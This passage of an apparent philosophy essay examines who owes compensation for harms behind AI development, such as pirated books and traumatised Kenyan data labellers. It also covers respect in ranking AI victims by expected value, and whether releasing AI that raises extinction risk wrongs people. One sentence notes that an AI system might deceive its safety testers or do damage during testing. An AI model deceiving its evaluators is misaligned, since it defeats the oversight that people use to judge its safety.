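Butt calls it "a nonsense" to charge a beneficiary with the full loss, because the loss may be enormous and the gain trivial. In this case the company would end up 48,000 units worse off than if it had never bought the data. Barry and Wiens consider a harder version of the driveway case, in which the owner had saved up for the paving, believes it is a gift and spends her savings on a holiday. They think it would be wrong for her neighbour to bear the whole cost, and they mention splitting it equally as one solution. If an equal split would leave her worse off than if nobody had paved her driveway,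 they suggest she might owe only what she would have paid for the holiday after buying the paving herself.

The share in the table applies if other companies bought the same dataset and gained 72,000 units from it. Total gains are then 96,000 units, and the buyers can cover the loss if each gives up three-quarters of its gain. If the other buyers refuse, the company may owe its whole gain. Barry and Kirby point out that one debtor's failure to pay doesn't excuse another.

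Paying out the whole gain still leaves the 3,000 short by 48,000 units. Goodin and Barry (2014), in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others*, discuss ways to allocate the remaining cost, including to public funds. A government that paid it would have to compare it with other public spending, including Safeguard.

So the principle supports Remedy less firmly than a wrongdoer's duty of repair does. If both programmes could be partly funded, the company could give a third of its budget to the 3,000 and spend the rest on Safeguard. This would produce about 77,300 expected units instead of 80,000, a small loss to accept in order to pay what it owes. But if Safeguard is all or nothing and 10¹⁴ future lives depend on it, each unit owed would have to count for more than 41,000 ordinary ones to justify choosing Remedy.

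Butt argues that someone who innocently benefits from a wrong becomes a wrongdoer herself if she learns of it, sees that nobody else will repair it and keeps the gain. She may then owe more than the gain. Goodin and Pasternak go further and argue that people who couldn't avoid a benefit still do wrong if they intend, in certain ways, to profit from the injustice. An AI company that went back to the same supplier after reading about its methods could no longer use Butt's argument to limit what it owes to what it gained.

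### Books, posts and records

AI developers train their models on text, images and records that other people made. Whether the developers owe anything for this depends on what they took, whether taking it was wrong, and who gained.

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without consent, covered both training a model on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But he ruled that it did not cover the millions of pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to keep in a permanent library. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. The agreement settles claims about past conduct and gives no licence for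 future training.

The party accused of the wrong paid this settlement, so it doesn't rest on the beneficiary-pays principle. The settlement also didn't measure the books' value to the model, because the court had found the training itself lawful. The principle is relevant to others who gained, such as a company that builds products on a model whose developer used pirated books. On Barry and Wiens's account, such a company owes nothing to an author whom the settlement has fully compensated. But the settlement left out many authors, partly because it covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and their claims remain open if the piracy wronged them too.

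When a company copies an author's book, the author still has the book and may not have lost a sale. Butt defines a victim as someone who is both wronged and harmed, so an author who lost nothing has no claim under his principle. But Barry and Wiens count the violation of a right as a wrongful harm even if it leaves the person no worse off, so on their view the same author could have a claim.

Other courts have disagreed about whether training is illegal. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but said that training on protected books without permission would often be illegal because AI could flood the market with competing works. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers brought their own suit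 against six AI companies, complaining that the Bartz payment of $3,000 is only 2% of the $150,000 that the law allows for a wilful infringement. In January 2026 music publishers brought a new suit against Anthropic, alleging that it had pirated more than 20,000 songs.

Most training data comes from people who will never sue, such as those who write forum posts and product reviews. Suppose a developer wrongly took posts from a billion people without asking and gained $10 billion from them. Each person would be owed $10 on average, which might be less than the cost of finding and paying many of them. A partial aggregator would also treat such small claims as irrelevant beside those of the 3,000.

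The law-firm example is a better model for these small contributors. A woman in the firm can have a claim on how it works even if she has no claim to a particular promotion. In the same way, a forum user can have a claim on how the developer works even though she can't point to a part of the model that is hers. The developer could answer that claim by letting people refuse the use of their writing, paying into a common fund or supporting the sites where they write. A patient whose medical records a supplier sold has a stronger, individual claim, because the disclosure may have harmed her directly.

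### Labelling violent text

In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label violent and sexual text. Sama's workers in Kenya read descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse, and OpenAI used their labels to build a filter to help keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama replied that they could earn up to $3.74 and that the rate also had to cover its other costs. Workers told the magazine that the material had left them mentally scarred. Sama ended the work months early, in February 2022.

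The main defence of such pay is that the workers consented to it. They presumably chose these jobs because their alternatives were worse, so a planner who compares their position with unemployment may conclude that they gained. Barry and Kirby describe Butt's answer, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the parties' dealings had been both consensual and just. By that comparison, if fair pay was $5 an hour and a worker received $2, she lost $3,000 over 1,000 hours, even if she would otherwise have earned nothing.

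This baseline is plausible, but it assumes that low pay can be unjust even when both sides gain from the bargain. Someone who thinks that free agreement makes any wage fair will deny that there was a wrong to profit from. That defence is much weaker for the trauma than for the wage, because people can knowingly accept low pay but can hardly judge in advance what months of reading about child abuse will do to them. They may also reasonably expect their employer to provide care.

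It is also uncertain who gained from the low pay. If OpenAI would have paid $12.50 an hour whatever Sama's wages were, Sama gained, not OpenAI. If Sama would have charged more to cover fair wages, OpenAI gained the difference. Butt thinks gains are easier to measure for companies than for individuals, whose gains depend on their tastes, but even for companies he has to estimate what contract they would have signed if wages had been fair.

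A developer that spends more than it earns might say it has no profit to give up. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa similarly argued that they would have been better off without apartheid. Barry and Kirby reply that a person can benefit by being brought into a good state, even if she would have been better off had history gone differently. On that account, the developer has benefited because it has a working filter. This makes the debt harder to escape, but it also removes the simplest way to measure it.

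Later evidence suggests that the Kenyan case was not isolated. In January 2025 American contractors sued Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, alleging that reviewing disturbing material had traumatised them and that the company had not protected them. A suit filed that May accuses Surge AI, a competitor, of wrongly treating its data workers as independent contractors. These are allegations, and the companies' customers are not defendants. The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. The sample is small, and a union helped to run the survey, so it may over-represent dissatisfied workers.

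Data workers have also begun to organise, and in April 2025 unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators in Nairobi. Collective bargaining can't repair old injuries, but unlike lawsuits and moral debts, it can produce an actual agreement on fair terms, so nobody has to guess what those terms would have been.

### Users and everyone else who is safer

Competition may force a company to pass its gains on to its customers. If the company in the budget case passed all 24,000 units on to 50 million users, each would have received 0.00048 units, worth about 14 minutes of her time. Under Butt's limit, the company would then owe nothing and each user would owe very little.

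Barry and Wiens think that shoppers who buy cheap clothes from sweatshops have a duty to the textile workers, even if they don't know how the clothes are made. They could meet this duty by compensating the workers or by pressing for reform. For chatbot users, pressing for reform is much more practical, because collecting a few pennies from each user would be wasteful. A company can collect the same money by raising its prices and paying the workers more. Butt suggests that there is a case for a public scheme to compensate victims when a wrong has many scattered beneficiaries. Such a scheme would also collect from users who ignored their debt.

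The labelling in Kenya made ChatGPT safer, so everyone the filter has protected has benefited from it. The group of beneficiaries could be much larger if work to prevent extinction also depends on underpaid labour. Suppose Safeguard were built with data that the 3,000 had already labelled, and that the labelling had left each of them 24 units worse off. Safeguard gives each of 8 billion people 0.00001 units in expectation, so if each gave up 0.000009 units, they could make good the whole loss and still be slightly better off. A planner who ranks options by expected value would ignore this loss, because neither programme can prevent something that has already happened. But the people Safeguard protects would still owe the 3,000 compensation.

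If the catastrophe would never have happened, Safeguard will have benefited nobody, so Butt's limit seems to cancel the debt. That can't be right, because the 3,000 have lost just as much either way. People who insure their houses owe the premium even if there is never a fire, and it seems fair to treat protection from catastrophe the same way and base the debt on expected benefit.

### Algorithmic reparation

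In 2021, Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed "algorithmic reparation", which would build repair into the systems themselves. They argue that efforts to make algorithms fair usually aim at neutral treatment, which reproduces existing inequalities in an unequal society. They would instead design systems to expose and undo such harms, guided by intersectionality, the study of how disadvantages such as those of race and gender combine.

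An example would be a hiring system that favours applicants from groups that earlier systems had wrongly rejected. The burden would fall on the applicants it turned away, nearly all of whom had wronged nobody. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring in 1973 by arguing that young white men had profited from wrongs the community did, and Fullinwider replied with his driveway example. Butt's limit gives some support to each side, because a man who gained 2 units from past discrimination may owe 2 units, but if he is denied a job worth 24 he loses twelve times as much.

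Critics can add that the system may favour people other than those the old system rejected, so the victims themselves may receive nothing. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex, which would rule out the most direct form of such a system.

Barry and Wiens suggest a milder remedy for the law firm, which is to put the men it promoted through a new, unbiased evaluation. But they see that this would fail if the firm had paid for training courses only for men, because the men would now be better qualified and would win again. Davis, Williams and Yang make a similar point about neutral algorithms. Paying to train the women would address the cause, and the burden could fall on the firm instead of the next man who applies for a job. An AI company that profited from a biased hiring system could likewise pay to train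 the people it shut out, up to the amount of its gain, without changing anyone's score.

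## Respect and the ranking of AI victims by expected value

Compensation can make up for what an AI system's victims have lost, but some victims also object that the reasons people give for putting extinction first imply that they matter less than other people. A planner could calculate the totals correctly and still give the 3,000 people in the budget case grounds for this complaint.

### Wrongs in the reason for an act

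An expressive objection holds that an act can be wrong because of the attitude it expresses. In *Expressive Theories of Law*, Anderson and Pildes identify that attitude by the reason a person acts on. In their example, a woman does not visit her mother in hospital. If she has a contagious illness and wants to protect her mother, she does nothing wrong. If she wants to spare herself an unpleasant afternoon, she is callous, although she could turn off the television for the same reason without wronging anyone.

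Anderson and Pildes treat respect as a limit on which reasons may justify an act, not as something to maximize, much as Nozick treats rights as limits on the pursuit of goals. The limit applies even to people who mean no harm. A white hotel guest who hands his car keys to the first black man he sees near the door, assuming the man is the valet, insults him whatever he intended, because what an act expresses depends on how it fits a community's history and practices.

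A dignitary objection is the narrower complaint that an act treats someone as having lower standing than other people. Neighbours who carelessly toss beer bottles onto your lawn are rude to you, but they don't necessarily treat you as their inferior. Segregation laws, however, publicly marked black Americans as an inferior caste.

### Three letters to the 3,000

Suppose the fund pays for Safeguard and an official has to write to the 3,000 people who would have benefited from Remedy. She could give them any of three reasons for the decision.

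The official can't honestly tell the 3,000 that other people's claims were stronger, because each person whom Safeguard protects can expect to gain far less than any of the 3,000 would have gained from Remedy. That reason would be respectful if it were true, as it might be if the money had gone to people who would otherwise certainly die. Here it would mislead the 3,000, which is itself disrespectful.

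It is true that the sum came out higher. She gave each unit the 3,000 would gain the same weight as a unit gained by anyone else, so she has not ranked them beneath anybody. They can reply that she owes each of them a comparison with another person, not with a total. This is the contractualist argument again, and describing it as a matter of respect doesn't make it stronger.

Ranking by totals can still insult people if the planner weights them unequally. In 1992 the American government refused to approve a revised version of Oregon's Medicaid ranking, partly because it thought the method valued disabled people's lives less than others'. The fund would face the same objection if it valued benefits by what each person could pay for them, since people who have lost their livelihoods can't pay much.

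An official who writes "Your harm is a distraction" to the 3,000 fails to treat them as equals. She treats their request as a nuisance, so that asking for help counts against them, instead of weighing their injuries and finding that something else matters more. She might mean only that publicity about one problem takes money from another, but she could say that with evidence and still count their injuries in full.

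The objection to this letter applies to the official's reason and doesn't show that Safeguard was the wrong choice. American law sometimes draws the same distinction. In 1970 Richmond, Virginia, annexed land that reduced the black share of its population from 52% to 42%. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the annexation's effect was lawful because the city's new ward elections gave black voters a fair share of power. The court still sent the case back for further findings on the city's purpose, because an intention to weaken black voters would have made the annexation unlawful whatever its effect. The fund is in an easier position than Richmond, because it can reconsider and choose Safeguard again for a reason it could defend to the 3,000.

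### Complaints from both sides

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's authors objected in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023). They wrote that the letter's concern with hypothetical risks came from an ideology that "ignores the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today", including the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft". One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

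Much of the statement concerns effects, such as distraction and the concentration of power. Its clearest complaint about dignity is that the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, "should have a say in this conversation". We can regard people as equals even when a calculation goes against them, but this is harder if we decide what goes into the calculation without giving them a say.

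One anonymous respondent to the AI expert survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

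People who fear an AI catastrophe also complain of being dismissed. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, calling existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calling it "just science fiction". *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and mentions critics in the *Washington Post* who thought such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

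A person can tell someone that her fear is unfounded and still respect her, since equals may disagree about facts. It is insulting, though, to explain the fear away without answering the arguments for it. Häggström thinks critics of AI safety rarely answer those arguments well. But he also speculates that some of them reject the risk because a danger to everyone fits badly with their politics, which explains their view away too. In his favour, he first argues at length that their view is mistaken.

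Both complaints have some merit, but one can be more serious than the other. A chief executive who is told that his fear is a fantasy loses little standing, whereas an underpaid data worker who is told that her injury is a distraction already has less say than the person telling her. But many people who fear extinction have no special power either, and they are entitled to an answer.

Häggström finds that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, but there are exceptions. A commenter on the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Yudkowsky complaining that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" had "derailed" the effort to prevent extinction. His complaint closely resembles the letter about distraction, although another commenter defends it as shorthand for a more careful argument.

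The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton shows how to rank one AI risk above another without insulting anyone. He called the possibility that machines will replace humans as the dominant intelligence a more serious threat than unfair AI systems, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres left out that clause when they quoted Hinton. Without it, a reader could easily think he was dismissing people who suffer discrimination.

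### Does talk of extinction lower concern for present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

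Three of the four groups of participants read five news headlines with short opening texts, each group on one topic, which was catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

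The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

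| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the claim about distraction. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they have no consistent evidence of distraction seems fair. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

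The experiments surveyed people's opinions after they had read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments also leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong about both public opinion and policy. He thinks advocates of AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

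These results concern the effects of talking about extinction, so they can't settle whether a planner treats victims with respect. Even if the headlines had made every participant more concerned about the 3,000, the official could still have told the 3,000 that their harm was a distraction. The experiments also don't support her factual claim. As a commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes, Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion is about whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern for present harms. The official would need evidence that talk of present harms reduces concern for catastrophe.

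### Adler's argument that only effects matter

Someone could accept all this and still doubt that disrespect matters apart from its effects. Matthew Adler, who also defends prioritarianism, raises this doubt in *Expressive theories of law*, the article Anderson and Pildes were replying to. He points out that a utilitarian would tell an official to say something if saying it satisfied more preferences, but the words would then matter only for what they caused. On his account, a stigmatising law harms people if it damages their self-respect, social status or access to good things, and it need not do any of these.

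Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, replies with the story of King Rex, a racist whose laws make black and Jewish people second-class citizens. Everyone else in the kingdom thinks Rex is an idiot, a private fund pays all the fines he imposes, and nobody's self-esteem suffers. Koppelman thinks Rex's victims still have a complaint, because people deserve recognition as equals. He also mentions the Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, whom tourists once mistook for a lift operator. Marshall played along and enjoyed telling the story, but the tourists had still insulted him.

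The examples are persuasive, although they suggest that disrespect without effects is a fairly small wrong. Koppelman discusses the legal scholar Steven Smith's objection that if people need recognition, denying it is just another bad consequence. He partly accepts this but answers that the insult to Marshall was complete before anything followed from it. Adler could perhaps accept that as a small addition to his list of harms. Adler later wrote, in *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, that he had criticised only theories about the linguistic meaning of official acts, and that he and Anderson and Pildes had "failed to join issue". His argument therefore doesn't refute their view that an act can be wrong because of the attitude behind it.

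A planner who thinks only effects matter can include the insult in her total. Safeguard leads by 8,000 units, so Remedy would rank first if an insulting letter harmed each of the 3,000 people by more than about 2.7 units. But she could avoid that harm by writing a letter that doesn't insult them. Anderson and Pildes reject this calculation because they think respect determines which reasons a planner may act on before she counts anything. In practice, the official should not call the 3,000 a distraction on either view. The views differ only where the insult would have no effect, such as in a private memo that nobody else will read.

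### Medical triage

Hospitals rank patients every day without insulting them. A nurse who sends a patient with a heart attack ahead of one with a broken wrist does not imply that the first matters more. After a train crash, medics may even pass over someone who would probably die despite treatment, and treat people they can save. These rankings depend on injuries and on what treatment can achieve, so anyone might come first on another day.

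Rankings that use criteria such as race or income are insulting. Anderson and Pildes give the example of white rescue workers who prefer to resuscitate white victims at the scene of a disaster. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients with kidney failure would receive dialysis, considering their income and occupation as well as their medical condition. A patient it rejected could reasonably think that the committee had judged his worth as a person.

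Triage shows that the official can put Safeguard first without disrespect. But a patient with a broken wrist usually gets treatment later the same day, whereas the 3,000 might never get help. If 10¹⁴ future lives depend on work to prevent extinction, some further cut in the risk will outrank almost any present injury, year after year. The same people would then always lose, even if each decision gave everyone equal weight. If they already belong to disadvantaged groups, as Jecker and colleagues fear, this pattern could come to look like treating them as an inferior class.

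### A say, a reason and a reserved share

Giving the 3,000 a say would answer the complaint that others decide without them. A vote wouldn't help much, because the people Safeguard protects outnumber them by more than two million to one. Instead, officials would have to hear their case and answer it before choosing, with a real possibility of changing their minds. A lottery would give the 3,000 a chance of winning without requiring officials to answer them. A fair hearing also wouldn't excuse a bad reason for the decision, such as that the 3,000 are a distraction.

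Stating a good reason helps only if it is the official's real reason and her actions fit it. Anderson and Pildes imagine a judge who tells a violent criminal that the state condemns his crime and then releases him without punishment. Nobody would believe the judge, or a fund that assured present victims of its concern every year but never spent anything on them.

A reserved minimum share would make the assurance more credible. Anderson and Pildes report that even token compensation seems to make wealthy landowners more willing to accept land reform, and suggest that this is because it recognises a serious loss. If both programmes can be partly funded, giving Remedy 5% of the budget would restore 3,600 units and forgo 4,000 expected units from Safeguard, a net loss of 400 units, or 0.5%. A fund devoted to present harms could similarly reserve a share for preventing catastrophe, to show people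 who fear catastrophe that it takes them seriously.

The share has to be large enough to do some good. A 5% share spread evenly would give each of the 3,000 only 1.2 units, and they might take it as an attempt to buy their silence. The same share could instead restore 150 people completely, but the fund would have to choose them fairly. If the fund had injured the 3,000 itself, recognition would also require it to admit the wrong and pay what it owed. If Safeguard works only with the full budget, setting aside even 5% would lose 80,000 expected units to provide 3,600. The fund could then reasonably refuse the share, provided it had heard the 3,000, told them the real reason and would consider their claim again when it had more money.

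## Whether these views also condemn imposing extinction risk

A fund that turns down Safeguard leaves an existing danger in place, whereas a company whose AI system might cause the catastrophe creates the danger. Suppose a release, Launch, would give a company's customers a useful system but raise everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in ten million. Launch would add 800 expected deaths, the same number that Safeguard would prevent. A riskier version would raise the chance by one percentage point and add 80 million expected deaths.

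### Creating a risk and failing to reduce one

A planner who counts only expected deaths sees no difference between going ahead with the safer Launch and refusing to pay for Safeguard. Many moral theories do, because they treat the reasons against causing a harm as stronger than the reasons against merely allowing it. In a standard example that D'Alessandro gives, it seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but permissible to leave one person to drown to save three.

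The competing interests also differ. On Curran's argument, a person's claim to Safeguard is too weak to compete with the claims of injured people who would otherwise get help. Someone who objects to Launch competes mainly with the company's wish to sell a product. She is also asking the company not to endanger her, rather than asking anyone to spend money on her. So a claim too weak to win public money could still be strong enough to stop a release.

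This reasoning is weaker if the company promised to spend its profits on Remedy. Cancelling Launch would then leave the 3,000 without help, and each of them has 24 units at stake, compared with 0.00001 for anyone the release endangers. An ambulance driver puts pedestrians at a tiny risk to get one patient to hospital, and hardly anyone thinks she needs their permission. The safer Launch looks similar if its profits really would pay for Remedy. But an ambulance driver may not impose a 1% risk of death on every pedestrian she passes, so the riskier Launch is much harder to excuse, whatever its profits pay for.

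### A right against risk

The company could say that it wrongs nobody unless the catastrophe happens. Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, describes a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks", in which Thomson turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson claims that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Judging an act by its risk can therefore give a different answer from judging it by its result, but this doesn't settle whether a risk that never leads to harm can wrong anybody.

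Another of Thomson's cases suggests that imposing a risk can infringe a right even when no harm results. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the man never finds out. Still, no amount of enjoyment could justify the act, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could punish it. Smith takes these as signs that the gunman infringed a right.

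John Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk on people harms them even if the risk never materialises, because it reduces their autonomy. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from someone who happens to step around it. Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* challenges this view. Whether or not such a risk counts as a harm, Oberdiek's point about autonomy applies unusually well to extinction, because people can move away from a dangerous factory but not from an AI catastrophe.

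A right against all risk would forbid too much, though, including driving and even making toast, which could start a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. If we instead permit every risk whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms, we are back to ranking by expected value, which lets a company endanger some people for the benefit of others. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid paralysis: counting only risks above a threshold as violations, or allowing justified infringements and requiring compensation for them.

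Smith shows two difficulties with a threshold. First, if it is one in 500,000, a man infringes nobody's rights when he chooses at random among 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it, and fires at a sleeper. Second, as in Huemer's bombing case, a limit on each person's risk favours spreading a danger over many people. Under such a limit, a factory owner should pour poisonous waste into a river with a million people living downstream rather than into a pond he shares with one neighbour.

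David McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes a right but thinks a good enough reason can justify the infringement. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, since wanting toast would then be reason enough. He instead distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If the revolver fires, no special explanation is needed, whereas a toaster that kills a neighbour must have gone wrong somehow.

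Sven Ove Hansson instead thinks everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed. Driving roughly meets this condition, because most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it.

| What infringes a right | Toast | Launch at 1 in 10 million | Launch at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
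| Any risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A risk above 1 in 500,000 | No | No | Yes |
| A risk of a harm that would not be abnormal (Smith) | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| A risk outside a fair system that benefits each person exposed (Hansson) | No | Probably | Probably |

The entries for Smith's proposal depend on how well the company understands its system. If engineers know how to make it safe, a catastrophe would mean something had gone wrong, as with the toaster. If nobody knows how, a catastrophe would need no more explanation than the gun going off, and its low probability would be less of an excuse.

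Launch probably fails Hansson's test because only a few companies impose the risk and they keep much of the gain. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) recommends starting any risk analysis by asking who is exposed, who benefits and who decides. In Launch, the company's leaders are in all three groups, while a farmer who never uses AI may only be exposed.

Imposing a risk is not justified merely because the risk to each person is small. *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory* compares pollution with a gunman in London who has vowed to kill one person at random. Each Londoner faces odds of several million to one, but the police should obviously stop him. The comparison fits a pollutant better than the safer Launch, since the gunman will certainly kill somebody and Launch will almost certainly kill nobody. The man with 100,000 revolvers is a closer comparison for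 Launch.

### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies these questions to an actual release. He imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. For someone with 40 years left, the jump would shorten their expected life by almost five months.

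Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He notes that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, that both the benefits and the possible losses are vastly greater in Altman's case, and that the driver at least asks his passengers for permission. Häggström thinks these differences together give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint. He is clearly right about permission, but the uncertain probability could turn out to be tiny, and helping millions of people is a much better reason to take a risk than saving five minutes.

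OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day. No such catastrophe followed, but that doesn't settle whether the release was right. *Risk Ethics* discusses an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced despite a 50% chance that it will collapse under a heavy load. If the bridge holds, the engineer was lucky, but his decision was still bad. Häggström makes a similar point about the first nuclear test in 1945. A report on whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere found this very unlikely but still recommended further work, and the test went ahead.

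Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter, such as 10⁻³⁰. But a release with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would kill 8,000 people on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who Nick Bostrom estimates could live on Earth in the future would raise the expected toll to 10 billion. But Häggström has come to think the argument doesn't need future generations, since the threat to people alive now is reason enough to act.

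The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. He would not consider a risk below that a good enough reason to halt AI development, mainly because AI might save humanity from other things that could destroy it. With the world's present population, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström won't name his own Faust parameter, but thinks the present risk is well above 10% and far too high.

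He warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. At 2% each, 35 independent releases would make extinction more likely than not. If all 35 together were limited to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 4.6 million expected deaths. A company can't work out its share without knowing how many systems its competitors will release, so Aaronson's figure makes more sense as a limit for governments to enforce on the whole industry.

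*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a forum post, draws a stronger conclusion from the way risks accumulate. If we accept a risk of extinction whenever someone offers a good reason, we will eventually go extinct, so we should refuse such risks now. This holds if the risks stay about the same size. But if the first release carried a 1% risk and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2%. One commenter replies that success with advanced AI might bring lasting safety, with no further gambles.

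The post allows exceptions for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction and for AI that prevents something worse than extinction, but companies could easily claim either one without much evidence. Häggström puts the burden of proof on the companies and doubts that their current safety tests can meet it. The tests cover only a fraction of the situations a system will encounter, the system might deceive its testers, and it could do damage during testing.

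### What developers say the risk is

The companies' leaders acknowledge the danger. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk at 10 to 25%. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, but that could include disasters short of extinction. If the whole risk were of extinction, a 10% chance would mean 800 million expected deaths and a 25% chance would mean 2 billion.

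These estimates are for AI in general, and developers rarely give a number for a single release. In its 2025 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes the risk of the model contributing to a later catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. That could mean one in a thousand or one in ten million, a 10,000-fold difference for the people exposed. If 100 releases contributed equally to a total risk of 10%, each would carry about 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths.

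The general estimates still count against the companies. A driver who thinks the jump is 10% likely to kill his passengers has less excuse than one who hasn't noticed the gap. Amodei and Altman's September 2026 calls for a slowdown are some evidence that they take the danger seriously, but someone who thinks an activity is this dangerous needs a very good reason to continue.

### The argument that everyone may gain

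The best reason available is that the people AI endangers could also benefit from it. Everyone will die eventually, most of them from diseases that better medicine might cure. If a successful release would give people many more years, a risk of dying sooner could be worth taking, as it is for a patient who needs dangerous heart surgery. The taxi passengers, by contrast, were not going to die if they waited for the bridge.

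Suppose the release either kills everyone at once, with probability *p*, or gives each person *g* extra years. Someone with *R* years left to live gains life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × *g* is more than *p* × *R*. The table shows how many extra years make up for the risk.

| Age | Years left | Extra years needed at 1% | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 7 months | 6 years 8 months | 20 years |
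| 50 | 33 | 4 months | 3 years 8 months | 11 years |
| 80 | 9 | 1 month | 1 year | 3 years |

This is a serious argument because, at a 1% risk of extinction, a modest medical advance would improve almost everyone's prospects. It also avoids the complaint that ranking by expected value sacrifices some people for others, because each person is taking a gamble in her own interest.

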